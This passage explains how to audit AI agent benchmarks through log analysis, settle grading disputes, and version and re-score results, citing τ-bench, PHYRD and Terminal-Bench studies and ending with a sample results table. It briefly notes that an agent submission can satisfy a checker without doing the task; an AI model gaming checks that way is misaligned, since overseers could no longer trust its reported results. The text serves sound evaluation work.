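A log records what an agent received, what it did and what it submitted. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses logs for quality control, to check whether an evaluation worked as intended. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that no benchmark score is credible without log analysis, because a pass or fail does not show its cause. Logs matter for accepted submissions too, because a submission can satisfy a checker without doing the task.

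Kirgis and colleagues tested the idea on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, with logs from 13 agents. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially where more capable agents did relatively worse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the logs, the airline's policy and the answer key, and people checked every task. Half of the tasks had faults. Nine had expected actions that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

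With the faulty tasks removed, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents almost never solved the removed tasks consistently, since 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 and 40.0% of the remaining 25 is 10. Impossible tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a search for faults that starts from failed runs. The model reviewers had instructions to stop if a run had passed, so the study doesn't show how many passes were undeserved. The 40.0% is probably the better estimate, though it may be too high.

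The model reviewers found most of the faults but also flagged many sound tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which people confirmed 23, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which they confirmed 24. The human review and an earlier one by a separate team at Amazon, which had flagged 24 tasks, also disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks. An auditor should therefore publish the reason for each decision as well as the list of faulty tasks.

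Logs often end with the agent's submission and omit the grading, which is the step an auditor most needs to see. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also recording what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision. A reviewer can then tell a wrong answer from a right one that the harness misread.

### Settling a dispute

Audits lead to disputes, because someone will object that a rejected answer was right or that an accepted one was wrong. The organizer can settle them in four steps:

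1. Return to the public specification, and check both the submission and the reference answer against it.
2. Rule on which answers are acceptable without knowing which systems would gain.
3. Apply the ruling to every stored submission, including those that nobody disputed.
4. Publish the new scores as a new version and keep the old ones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, set out rules of this kind for a benchmark of 106 problems in theoretical physics. When an answer disagrees with the reference solution, they check both against the conditions in the public question and look for errors in their own material before concluding that the model is wrong. They apply the same decision to all the models. A different valid derivation counts as correct, but a correct formula is not enough if the question also asks for its derivation.

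One dispute was over the phrase "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" in a question. This could mean derivatives with respect to *N* or to log *N*, which give different formulas. Zhang and colleagues accepted both readings, as long as the answer stated its convention and used it consistently. Without this condition, a model could switch between the readings and still receive credit.

Their rules do not require the person making the ruling to be unaware of which model gains. Adding this requirement would be useful, because either reading of an ambiguous question can be defended, and a reviewer who knows the rankings may favor one reading without meaning to.

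 The organizer can reduce this risk by having the reviewer write down the acceptable answers before seeing any submissions.

### Re-scoring and new versions

If the error was only in the checker, the organizer can re-score the stored submissions without rerunning the systems. If the task changes, the old submissions were produced for a different task, so the organizer has to rerun the systems, as happened for one of the FrontierMath corrections.

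Sometimes a mismatch between a test and the instructions can be fixed by changing either one. On one Terminal-Bench task, a test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. Buchanan and colleagues kept the test and added the requirement to the instructions. That is fair to future systems, but it would be unfair to hold earlier submissions to a rule their agents never saw.

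The researchers ran 19 agents on both the old benchmark and the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the line they fitted to the scores, 50% on the old version corresponds to about 54% on the new one. The ranking changed little, with no agent moving more than three places. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 climbed three places and scored more than 7 points above the line, while the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so weak agents had little chance to gain from the repairs. Adding the same correction to every old score would therefore have been wrong.

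The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also removed flawed airline tasks from τ-bench. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned version, the leaderboard computes every metric from scratch on the remaining tasks and uses those metrics in its main results.

A version number should cover everything that can change a verdict: the task text, key, tests, environment, resource limits, and any judge model and its instructions. LiveMCPBench, one of the benchmarks that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited, has a language model write new grading criteria for each task on every run, so no two runs use exactly the same test. Across 23 runs of the same setup, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The changing criteria account for only part of that range, because the agent's own behavior also varied.

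### A sample results table

The five median programs show what a published table could look like. Suppose version 1.1 of the harness adds the list 6, 1, 2, 4 to the original test but still compares text, and the developer of C has objected:

| Submission | Status | Checker | Version | Scope | Evidence or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified | Text comparison | 1.1 | One odd-length and one even-length list | No dispute |
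| B | Refuted | Text comparison | 1.1 | Same two lists | Returns 4 for 6, 1, 2, 4, whose median is 3; accepted in version 1.0 |
| C | Unverified | Text comparison | 1.1 | Same two lists | Open dispute: prints "2.0", and the specification allows any numeric format |
| D | Refuted | Text comparison | 1.1 | Same two lists | Returns 3 for 6, 1, 2, whose median is 2 |
| E | No output | None | 1.1 | None | Cause of the missing submission unknown |

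*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses similar labels: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. "Inconclusive" means that a check settled nothing, and "not evaluated" means that nobody ran one. The label "unverified" covers both cases, and the final column shows which one applies.

An unresolved case also affects the total score. *AgentEval* (2026) recommends reporting a range instead of forcing each unknown into pass or fail. With *n*₊ verified submissions, *n*? unresolved ones and *N* completed ones in all, the range runs from

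*n*₊/*N* to (*n*₊ + *n*?)/*N*.

Of the four programs received, one is verified and one is unresolved, so the score is between 25% and 50%. E is listed separately. The range accounts for the unresolved verdict but not for chance or for errors in the settled verdicts.

Under the specification, C is right. Version 1.2 would compare numbers instead of text and re-score all four stored programs on the same two lists. C would become verified, the other three would keep their status, and the score would be 50%.
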